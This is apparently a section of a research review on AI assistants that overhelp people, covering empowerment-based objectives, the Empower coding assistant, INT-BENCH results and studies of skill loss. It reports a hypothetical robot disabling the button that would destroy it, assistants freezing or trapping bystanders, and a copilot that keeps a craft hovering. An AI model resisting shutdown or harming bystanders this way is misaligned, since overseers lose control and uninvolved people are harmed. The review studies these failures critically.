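They first tested this in simulation, on a grid where blocks trapped a person trying to reach a goal the robot couldn't see. The table gives results for a person who started in the center with a block on each side.

| How the robot chose its moves | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
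| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximized empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

A robot that guessed the person's goal wrong sometimes put a block on the real goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the robot no new evidence, so neither of them moved again. The empowerment robot avoided this deadlock but took longer, so a robot with a short and accurate list of likely goals should use that list.

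Du and colleagues also ran what they believed was the first successful test of the idea with real users. Twenty people tried to land a spacecraft between two flags in a difficult video game, with a software copilot that could override their controls. Computing empowerment exactly was too slow, so the researchers roughly estimated it from how widely the craft's final positions varied over ten random sequences of moves. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot that had this empowerment bonus and 17% of the time with one that lacked it. The copilot with the bonus had learned to slow and steady the craft.

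The copilot also earned a reward when the craft landed in the right place, so it was not entirely free of goals, even though it couldn't see where that place was. When the researchers made the empowerment bonus too large, the copilot hovered and kept the player from landing, because a craft in the air can go to many more places than one on the ground.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extended the approach to more complicated settings with a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations. Neural networks learn how much the person's current action changes the probability of each later state, and the assistant maximizes

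E[ Σ γ^t × I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t) ]

where a_t is the person's action at time t, s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later, and γ is the discount factor. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with this assistant, 69 with one that moved at random and 5 with the method from *AvE*. The experiments included no real people.

The same work proves a link between empowerment and reward. If 𝓔 is effective empowerment and J is the person's average reward over all the goals she might have, then

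√𝓔 ≤ (β ÷ e) × J

where β is how consistently she pursues her goals and e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of average reward. The proof assumes a long time horizon, a world in which she can eventually reach any state, and goals spread evenly over all the states. Real people's goals cluster around a few things they care about, and a guarantee about the average doesn't protect the one goal a particular person has.

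### An assistant that stops at decisions

A programmer may accept a large block of code from an AI assistant and then spend several minutes fixing the part that rests on a wrong assumption. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called Empower, which trains the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

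They argue that someone who types predictable text has little influence over what follows. The mutual information between her next token (a word or part of a word) and the later text can't exceed the entropy of that token. If the token is nearly certain, its entropy is close to zero, and the assistant might as well write it for her.

To find the predictable parts, the researchers take existing programs and ask a language model how probable each next token is. They keep the longest continuation that satisfies

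−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η

which is the same as requiring its total probability to exceed 2^(−η). With η = 1, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30.

| Token | Its probability | Total probability so far | Bits so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.10 | Continue |
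| 3 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.26 | Continue |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.99 | Stop before this token |

An assistant trained on examples like this writes three tokens and stops. The fourth might determine whether the program sorts a list or searches it, so the assistant leaves that choice to the programmer. Because the rule multiplies the probabilities, it also cuts off a long run of tokens that are each fairly likely. If each had a probability of 0.95, the assistant would stop after 13.

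Training is cheap because the method needs no user ratings or guesses about what users want. But the method measures how surprising a choice is, which can differ from how much the choice matters. A variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, while a careful programmer may want to reconsider an easily predicted default, such as storing dates in the American format.

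Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on a language model's attempted solutions to 4,138 competition problems. They tested the assistants on 554 other problems, with a language model playing the programmer, who could accept or reject each suggestion before adding some code. When Google's Gemma-3-27B played the programmer and a small Llama model assisted it, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems with Empower and 7.0% with the best alternative. With a larger Llama model as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. When that programmer had a different assistant, Qwen3-8B, the advantage shrank to about two percentage points (21.8% against 19.8%). The published comparisons are all between assistants, so they don't show how the simulated programmer would have done alone.

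Eighteen people then tried the method. Each spent 25 minutes on a Python problem without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with one assistant and 15 with another. One assistant used Empower, and the other was an untrained version of the same model that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
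|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015), though participants didn't reliably find one assistant's suggestions more relevant than the other's. They rejected more than 90% of each assistant's suggestions.

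The study can't show that people liked Empower because it stopped at decisions, since Empower also interrupted them less often and made shorter suggestions. A simple assistant that did those two things might have been just as popular. The setting for η adds to this concern. The simulations used 0.32, which gives a threshold of 0.80, but the human study used 4, which gives a threshold of about 0.06. With η at 4, the assistant in the example would have continued past the fourth token and made the decision for the programmer.

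### Options that people don't want

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* raises the objection that its own method, maximizing empowerment, might lead an assistant to try to talk a couple out of having a child. Parents lose many options, including most of their choices about where to go on vacation. Marriage, a mortgage and a promise to a friend also limit people's options, and people often want them partly for that reason.

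More options can also make each one harder to get. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace Klyubin's measure with one based on goals:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals a person might have. C(g) is the probability that she would attain goal g if she pursued it, reduced for any delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that a few reliable options count for more than many doubtful ones. The suggested value is 2. With that value, two goals she is certain to attain give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits.

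Suppose she chooses from a menu of k options and makes mistakes according to the softmax rule, with β = 2. She gets the option she wants with probability e² ÷ (e² + k − 1).

| Options | Chance that she gets the one she wants | Heitzig and Potham's measure | Log₂ of the number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |

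An assistant using the measure in the last column would keep adding options forever, while one using Heitzig and Potham's measure would offer about six. The second assistant would also sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, in case the person had given the order by mistake.

This answers the worry about overwhelming people, but it doesn't help the couple, who aren't confused by their options. The measure still counts every vacation they will never take. The measure can even work against a person who wants to get rid of the assistant. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the robot usually lets her pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently reduce what she can do. Heitzig and Potham consider it unclear whether this is undesirable, but it seems plainly so if she has thought about it and wants the robot gone.

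A more promising reply is to let the assistant learn something about the person's goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant could start by counting all goals equally and then give more weight to those the person seems to have. Du and colleagues also propose combining goal inference with empowerment. Their grid results suggest why, since goal inference was faster when the robot had the right candidate goals and empowerment was safer when it didn't. An assistant that combined the two would stop protecting the couple's vacations once it had even modest evidence that they want a child.

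### Other people's options

An assistant that keeps a manager's calendar flexible might reserve every good meeting room, leaving her colleagues with none. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use this example to introduce what they call bystander disempowerment. They measure it as

D = J(bystander, reference assistant) − J(bystander, trained assistant)

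where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with a discount. The reference assistant acts at random. If D is positive, the trained assistant has left the bystander with less influence than the random one would have.

The team, which includes Kleiman-Weiner, generated 400 small grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and boxes that could block the way. One version of the assistant maximized the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal. The table shows how often each version disempowered the bystander. Each row covers 100 grids.

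| What the assistant could do | Maximized the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant harmed the bystander even though doing so was not part of either objective. In some grids, it pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal. In others, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left him there because freeing him didn't help the user.

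The last row shows the largest difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant inferring a goal froze the bystander because it treated his movements as interference. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop him. The 27% figure may also be low partly because the comparison is with an assistant that acts at random. That assistant presumably freezes the bystander sometimes, which makes it easier for a trained assistant to look harmless.

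One remedy is for the assistant to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. The researchers tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. Someone therefore has to decide how much of the user's benefit to give up. Maximizing the sum also allows a large gain for one person to outweigh a total loss for another.

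Heitzig and Potham designed their objective to prevent that. They combine people's individual power I into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects those with the least. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 2 bits each. The sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so P is 1. If one rises to 3 bits and the other falls to 1, the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8 and P drops to about 0.68, although the total number of bits is unchanged. Even if the first person rose to 10 bits, P would still be slightly below 1. No gain for her can make up for his loss.

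A higher ξ extends this protection to larger groups' gains. At ξ = 3, if eight people have 1 bit of power each, no gain to seven of them could justify taking the eighth person's only bit. The full objective also adds up power over time and penalizes uncertainty about it.

Heitzig and Potham derive these formulas from stated principles, such as treating people anonymously and preferring equal power, so a reader who rejects one can see what else would change. But they have tested the objective only in worked examples, and it depends on an accurate model of how people behave. The value of ξ is also a moral choice that can't be derived mathematically. For example, an office manager might reasonably accept a small loss for one colleague if it helped seven others a great deal.

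### With the assistant and without it

Even when an assistant helps only one person, it can increase what she can do while it is running but leave her no better off when it stops. In an invented example, an office worker can produce four kinds of report by herself, which gives her 2 bits. The table shows her position after a year with each of two assistants.

| Assistant | What she can do with it | What she can do without it |
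|---|---|---|
| Writes every formula for her | 16 kinds of report, 4 bits | 2 kinds, 1 bit |
| Teaches her as they work | 8 kinds, 3 bits | 8 kinds, 3 bits |

An assistant that maximized her empowerment while it was present would write every formula, because 4 is more than 3. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* measures empowerment this way, by calculating her influence while she is interacting with the assistant.

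How much of the gain lasts depends on the kind of help. If a robot clears a hallway and leaves, the hallway stays clear. But the copilot steadied the spacecraft only while connected, and players may or may not have become better pilots.

Neither user study tested whether people performed better on their own after using the assistant. Ellis and colleagues measured people's preferences and how they used the suggestions, and their simulations measured success at the task. Participants in the human study worked unaided only at the beginning, so the results can't show whether they learned anything. Another unaided problem at the end, with a comparison group that had practiced alone, would have measured their independent performance. The fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues showed that people can do better with an assistant and then worse once it is removed.

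One of the scores in the simulations even treats the programmer's own work purely as a cost. A correct program earns

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

For a 300-token program, the score is 0.86 if she writes all of it, 0.93 if she writes 100 tokens and reads the assistant's other 200, and 0.97 if the assistant writes all of it and she only reads. Like the count of actions in *AssistanceZero*, this score suits someone who only wants the finished product.

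Researchers disagree about whether losing a skill is a loss of empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants and defines it by whether people's judgments and actions remain true to their own values. It describes a case of deskilling that it doesn't count as disempowerment. That conclusion fits an office worker who has decided that formulas aren't worth her time, but not one who never made that decision.

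Heitzig and Potham propose making the assistant plan for its absence by assuming a certain chance at each step that it will stop working. In a simplified version, let q be the chance that the office worker has to manage without it. The first assistant in the table gives her 4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 4 − 3q bits on average, and the second gives her 3 either way, so teaching is better if q is more than one-third. This is close to the two-period objective for caregivers, with a possible breakdown in place of the day the child leaves home.

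The hedge works only if the assistant knows that people gain and lose skills. Heitzig and Potham's framework allows for this, since people's behavior can depend on what has happened to them. They expect their robot to teach useful skills but haven't proved that it would. If the designer leaves learning out and the assistant believes that the worker will always have 2 bits on her own, it values writing the formulas at 4 − 2q and teaching her at 3 − q. Writing them has the higher value for every q below 1, so the assistant would keep writing her formulas however likely it was to break down.

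## How do current AI assistants help, and what does it do to people's abilities?

Researchers have started to measure how real assistants behave when someone is partway through a problem. *AI Assistants Overassist* does this with a test called INT-BENCH, a game in which language models, the systems behind today's chat assistants, must choose whether to wait or step in, as the father did.

### When language models step in

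In the game, one language model plays a student and writes out its reasoning on a problem. Another plays the teacher and sees that reasoning 50 characters at a time, or about eight words. After each piece, the teacher either waits for more or sends its only message. The student then discards whatever it wrote after that point, reads the message and continues to an answer. The student has already attempted the problem without help, so the researchers know whether it would have succeeded alone.

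The 1,500 problems were split evenly between mathematics, buggy computer code, and brain teasers. The student was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 43% of them by itself. Four stronger models took turns as the teacher: GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3.2.

The teachers sent a message on 90% of the problems, after seeing an average of 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B intervened before seeing 100 characters of it. On problems the student would have solved alone, GPT-5.2 intervened 98% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B every time.

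Under the takeover model, a helper should behave this way if it gives no extra value to the learner's own success. Such a helper loses something by waiting and gains nothing, however skilled the learner is. The results were similar when the researchers told the teachers to intervene only if truly necessary.

In another version, the teacher saw the student's whole attempt and whether the answer was right before deciding whether to step in. The models then stepped in on 54% of the problems, and on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. So they could hold back when they were shown that help was unnecessary, but without that information they rarely waited to see whether the student needed it.

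Fifty people also played the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers. The table compares people and models on those problems when both saw the reasoning piece by piece.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Share of the reasoning they saw first | 74% | 24% |
| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded | 37% | 72% |
| Messages that gave the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
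| Messages that nearly gave the solution | 29.7% | 45.1% |
| Messages that only approved of the student's reasoning | 5.4% | 0% |

People who saw the whole attempt first still stepped in on 40% of the problems that the student had solved, while the models' rate dropped to zero. Some of the people's messages praised the student or confirmed the answer, and others pointed out a bad step on the way to a right answer. A teacher might reasonably do either, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that people helped too much. How early a helper speaks and how much it reveals are better signs of overhelping than how often it speaks.

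The models' messages raised the student's scores. When the teacher saw the reasoning piece by piece, 25.5% of the answers went from wrong to right after a message and 5.4% went from right to wrong. On the code problems, the student gained 24 points if it had to answer immediately after the message and 17 points if it could keep reasoning, most likely because the message already contained the answer.

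The help made almost no difference on new problems that needed the same skill. Accuracy changed by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in code and +4 in brain teasers, about the same as when the student saw only its own earlier attempt. This is weak evidence about human learning, because the student was a language model that "learned" only by having the earlier exchange included in the text it read before the new problem. It doesn't get discouraged or retain a lesson from one week to the next. The findings about the teachers' behavior are more solid, although they also come from interactions with a simulated student, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer models that may behave differently.

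### Can the models tell what a learner needs?

Harootonian and colleagues tested about a dozen language models on the network task, in which a teacher reveals one connection to a learner. Most scored close to the ideal teacher, and most models' choices best fit the equation for a teacher who infers what the learner knows. These results suggest that a poor grasp of what learners know may not be why assistants overhelp.

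The researchers then gave the models the prompt that had improved human teaching. The models marked sensible connections as ones the learner might not know, but their later teaching didn't reliably improve and sometimes got worse, although many of the models had little room to improve. Harootonian and colleagues also warn that a model could have learned a shortcut for picking the same connections without representing what the learner knows.

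The good scores on the network task are compatible with the poor scores on INT-BENCH. In the network task, the teacher must reveal exactly one connection after the learner has finished, so it can't speak too early or say too much. The task tests whether a model can choose a lesson, and a model may do that well but judge poorly whether the learner needs one yet.

### Taking the assistant away

Overhelping matters less if people still learn just as much. Liu and colleagues tested whether they do in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first two, the fraction experiments, people lost their AI assistant without warning before the last three problems. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. After one easy question, people answered five more with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then everyone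 answered three alone.

| Experiment | Correct alone, after AI | Correct alone, control | Skipped alone, after AI | Skipped alone, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The researchers used skipping as a measure of persistence. A wrong answer carried no penalty, so anyone who skipped had chosen not to try. In the reading experiment, they also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, because nobody could have read the passage in that time.

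The researchers excluded 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group in the first experiment because its screening was flawed. In the second, they excluded about 12% of each group. The second experiment's gap in correct answers was still unlikely to be due to chance (p = .019), but its gap in skipping could easily have been (p = .24). Both gaps were clear in the reading experiment, although its pretest was a single question. The evidence that people did worse alone is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more.

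Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people might give up. Getting answers in seconds may make ordinary effort feel excessive, and people who don't work alone never find out what they can do. The second reason resembles the explanation for why children persist less after an adult takes over. People may instead have given up because they were annoyed. They had just lost a tool that would answer anything, and they earned the same whatever they did. The control groups in the last two experiments also lost a sidebar, but theirs held only old solutions or test-taking tips.

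In the second fraction experiment, the loss was concentrated among the 61% of the AI group who said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They got 65% of the final problems right, compared with 77% for the control group. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification got 76% right, and the 12% who reported not using the assistant got 89% right.

Liu and colleagues caution that the comparison between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints isn't necessarily causal, so it doesn't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe. People who ignored the assistant had much the same experience as the control group, yet they scored 12 points higher, presumably because more able or more determined people were more likely to ignore it. Self-selection could also explain some of the difference between people who wanted answers and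 people who wanted hints. The groups didn't differ reliably on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems, too few to distinguish people very well.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked. The cause is again unclear. The help may have reduced how much they learned, or they may have asked for it because they were finding the puzzles hard.

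### A school and a programming library

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a classroom experiment in which high school students practiced mathematics, some with access to GPT-4. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students at a large school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had "GPT Tutor", which was instructed to give hints one at a time without revealing the whole answer. Its instructions also included the solution to each problem and the mistakes students often make.

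During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had never had access to it. GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss, but its students did no better than the group with textbooks.

GPT Tutor was designed to give hints rather than answers, and it also had correct solutions to work from. GPT Base had to solve each problem itself and could get it wrong. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant's design can prevent the harm, but not how much of the benefit came from the hints.

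Adults learning something for work can also learn less when AI helps them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives a slightly wider gap, with averages of 50% for the assisted group and 67% for the other. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to find them. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but a difference that small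 could be chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the assisted programmers' screens and sorted them by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
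| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as programmers with no assistant. The 86% comes from just two people, so it mainly shows that someone can take code from an assistant and still understand it. Because the programmers chose their own methods, the table has the same weakness as the comparison between answers and hints. Those who kept asking for fixes were the slowest and scored the lowest, as one would expect if they were already struggling.

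Assistants that write and run code by themselves have since become common. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with these assistants, because the user no longer has to think about what to ask. Their experiment didn't test this.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next, despite a stricter warning. The researchers then switched to another recruitment site and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also recruited online and asked people not to use outside help, so some of their "unassisted" answers may have come from another chatbot. This would distort their results in an unknown direction.

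### Why some AI tutoring helps

Other trials have found that AI help improves learning. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to study algebra or statistics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group with no hints. The difference between the ChatGPT and tutor groups was not significant, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT's hints were better. Harootonian and colleagues also cite a 2025 randomized trial by Greg Kestin and colleagues, in which an AI tutor designed around research on teaching outperformed active learning in class.

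These results conflict less with the findings of harm than they seem to, because the comparison groups had different things to learn from. Pardos and Bhandari compared learners who got hints with learners who got no help. In the fraction experiments, people in the control group saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so they already had both practice and feedback. The assistant could add little to that, and it made the practice easy to avoid.

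In an invented example, a learner gains 2 units of skill from each problem she works out and half a unit from each solution she only reads. The table shows what she gains from ten problems, depending on how many she could solve without help.

| How she practices | Could solve 8 alone | Could solve 2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with no feedback | 16 | 4 |
| Alone, with solutions after her mistakes | 17 | 8 |
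| Copies every answer from an assistant | 5 | 5 |
| Gets hints that rescue half the problems she would miss, then solutions to the rest | 18.5 | 14 |

Copying is far worse than practice for the stronger learner. For the weaker learner, it is slightly better than working with no feedback and worse than working with solutions. A researcher could therefore find that the same assistant helps or harms the weaker learner, depending only on the comparison group.

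Hints look best for both learners, but the table counts a problem solved with a hint as teaching as much as one solved alone. If the hint leaves the learner little to work out and the learner gains only half a unit, the last row falls to 17 and 8, the same as practice with solutions. This might be what happened with GPT Tutor, whose students scored very well in practice but then did no better than the textbook group.

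Most of the conflicting results fit this explanation. GPT Base and the assistants in the experiments by Liu and by Shen and Tamkin would all give a complete answer on request. Pardos and Bhandari's learners got hints, and GPT Tutor had instructions not to give the whole answer. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentor with a rule against giving answers helped disadvantaged students manage their own studying, although that is a different outcome from solving problems alone. Of these experiments, only Bastani's randomly assigned people to an assistant that gives answers or one that gives hints, so the explanation depends mainly on comparing studies that differ in many other ways.

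Using a newer model doesn't seem to change the effect on learning by itself. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many earlier studies, found no significant difference in results between model versions, platforms, types of learning task or lengths of study. None of these categories separates assistants that give answers from those that give hints.

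How people use an assistant may matter as much as how it is designed. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game with an AI assistant and then without it. The assistant raised their scores while they had it but made no reliable difference afterwards. The better people did with it, the worse they tended to do alone (correlation −0.31). But those who explained their reasoning to it on at least 40% of their turns did better alone than a control group that never had an assistant, though they may have been more thoughtful players to begin with. People who had used the assistant rated their success in the unaided round higher than the control group rated theirs.

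### Conversations outside the laboratory

Everyday AI use happens outside lessons, and nobody tests users afterwards. In *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of learning in 128,569 public conversations about coding and writing. They labeled each of the users' 491,685 messages by how much thinking it showed. About 32% showed some mental effort, such as following up on an answer or applying it. Only 4.9% were "constructive", meaning that the user tested, revised or extended an idea.

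Constructive messages were more common in coding (5% to 15%, depending on the collection) than in writing (2% to 5%). Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because faulty code fails to run, which gives the user something to investigate, while a user can accept a polished paragraph without asking why it is better.

About a third of the assistants' replies offered what the researchers count as scaffolding, such as an explanation, feedback or a hint that left the user something to do. Users were more likely to write a constructive message after one of these replies than after a plain answer, although in one collection of writing conversations the difference could have been due to chance. Constructive messages were most common in conversations where the assistant gave feedback or explanations. They were less common when it asked the user questions than in other scaffolded conversations, especially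 if the user had come to learn. An assistant that answers every request with a question may therefore not make people think harder.

At least some of the causation probably runs the other way, since users who were already thinking hard were more likely to get a scaffolded reply. The labels also don't measure what anyone learned. Someone who says nothing after receiving a script may spend the next hour studying it, which the log wouldn't record.

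*Who's in Charge?* rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, from one week in December 2025, for the risk that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments, or act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of forming false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In some of the worst cases, people sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had written, then told the assistant that the message hadn't sounded like them.

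The study generally doesn't count a lost skill as disempowerment, so the low rate for software doesn't show that programmers are keeping their skills. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers train assistants partly on such ratings, so if people also like being given the whole answer, training will reward overhelping. The authors add that some people may really want to defer to an assistant, in which case high ratings aren't a mistake.

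### Months and years

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of removing the assistant. Lasting harm could mean that people lose a skill they already have, which researchers call deskilling, or never learn a new one. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were at risk of never learning Trio, which was new to them.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from doctors. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at several medical centers that had begun to use AI in colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have become less observant, which would leave patients worse off whenever the AI was switched off. But the study only compares two periods, and other things may have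 changed between them. For example, if doctors started to use the AI mostly on the patients at highest risk, the remaining patients would have fewer adenomas to find.

Other research on professionals has found no lasting gain in ability, a milder result than a loss. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training. The consultants could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it. That may be acceptable to consultants who don't want to become data scientists.

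Studies that follow people for longer have had mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer* describes a study lasting several weeks in which people's accuracy before getting AI help in each session didn't detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items just after using the AI declined from week to week. It also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI help raised performance at the time but had no detectable effect on skill afterwards. Liu and colleagues cite a randomized trial by André Barcaui (2025), which found that undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse later.

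The longest record comes from a commercial mathematics platform. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions from the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. Because students weren't assigned to use AI, the study compares problems that a chatbot can easily answer with problems that it can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. If AI is responsible, the decline should be greatest where students could most easily use it unseen. This is better than a before-and-after comparison, but it assumes that nothing else affected those same problems at the same time. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a highly competitive field, where newer users practice in a way that looks like working with AI, but notes that its tests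 can't establish that AI caused the change.

A trial that gave some people an assistant for a year and then tested everyone without one would be much more informative. Researchers would have to test everyone again some weeks later to distinguish a lost skill from a temporary reluctance to work without help. They would also have to account for changes to the assistants during the trial. Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4, Shen and Tamkin tested GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5. Developers have since replaced all three with models that can do far more of a person's work.

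## How could an assistant be built to strengthen competence?

Developers who judge an assistant only by the finished work give it no reason to hold back. It will write the office worker's formula every time, because that gets her a good formula soonest. To change this, they have to count what she can do afterwards:

value of a response = value now + w × later unaided performance

The immediate value includes the finished task and the time she saves. As in the two-period objective for caregivers, the weight w on later value grows with the number of similar tasks she will face alone and with how much they matter to her.

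In an invented example, the assistant can write the formula, write it with an explanation, or give a hint.

| Response | Value now | Later chance of success alone | Total if w = 0 | Total if w = 10 | Total if w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the formula | 10 | 0.20 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Writes and explains it | 9 | 0.35 | 9 | 12.5 | 16 |
| Gives a hint | 6 | 0.60 | 6 | 12 | 18 |

The assistant should write the formula if w is below about 6.7, explain it if w is between 6.7 and 12, and give a hint if w is above 12. So an assistant that counts what she learns still won't turn every request into a lesson. But the choice depends on an estimate of how much each response teaches. If a hint raised her later chance only to 0.40, it would be worth 14 at w = 20, no more than writing the formula, and the explanation would be best.

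### When to speak

A driver who parks in the same garage every evening may learn to ignore his car's collision warnings and then miss one that matters. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model an assistant that stays silent in such routine situations to keep its user's attention.

In this model, a person makes a series of decisions, each right or wrong. Working alone, they usually do well on familiar tasks and badly on unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always correct, but the person follows it with probability θ, which represents their engagement. The assistant can observe how familiar the task is and whether the decision was right, but not θ, so its decision problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

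Engagement falls when the assistant gives advice that the person didn't need:

θ_new = θ × (1 − η)

It rises when advice prevents a mistake, and also when the person makes a mistake after ignoring advice or receiving none:

θ_new = θ + (1 − θ) × η

η sets how fast engagement, θ, changes. Suppose η is 0.3 and the driver starts with θ = 1. Five needless warnings in his own garage lower θ to about 0.17. He then drives into an unfamiliar garage, where he would judge the gap correctly only 30% of the time alone. With a warning, his chance is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.3, or 42%. If the car had not warned him at home, he would have followed this warning and been certain to judge the gap correctly.

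Steyvers and Mayer simulated 100 decisions, switching between familiar and unfamiliar tasks every 20. The simulated user was right 91% of the time with an assistant that planned when to stay silent, 85% with one that always advised, and 77% with one that never advised. In another set of simulations with the same default settings, the gap between the planning assistant and the one that always advised was smaller, at 86.6% to 83.6%. No people took part, so the equations for engagement are still assumptions.

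The user's skill never changes in this model. The assistant stays quiet on easy tasks so that the user will listen to its advice on hard ones, where a learner would gain most from practice. When the researchers lowered the user's accuracy on familiar tasks from 100% to 80%, the best policy was to advise on every task. The assistant therefore protects the user's reliance on good advice, which helps a driver avoid a wall but doesn't make the driver more competent.

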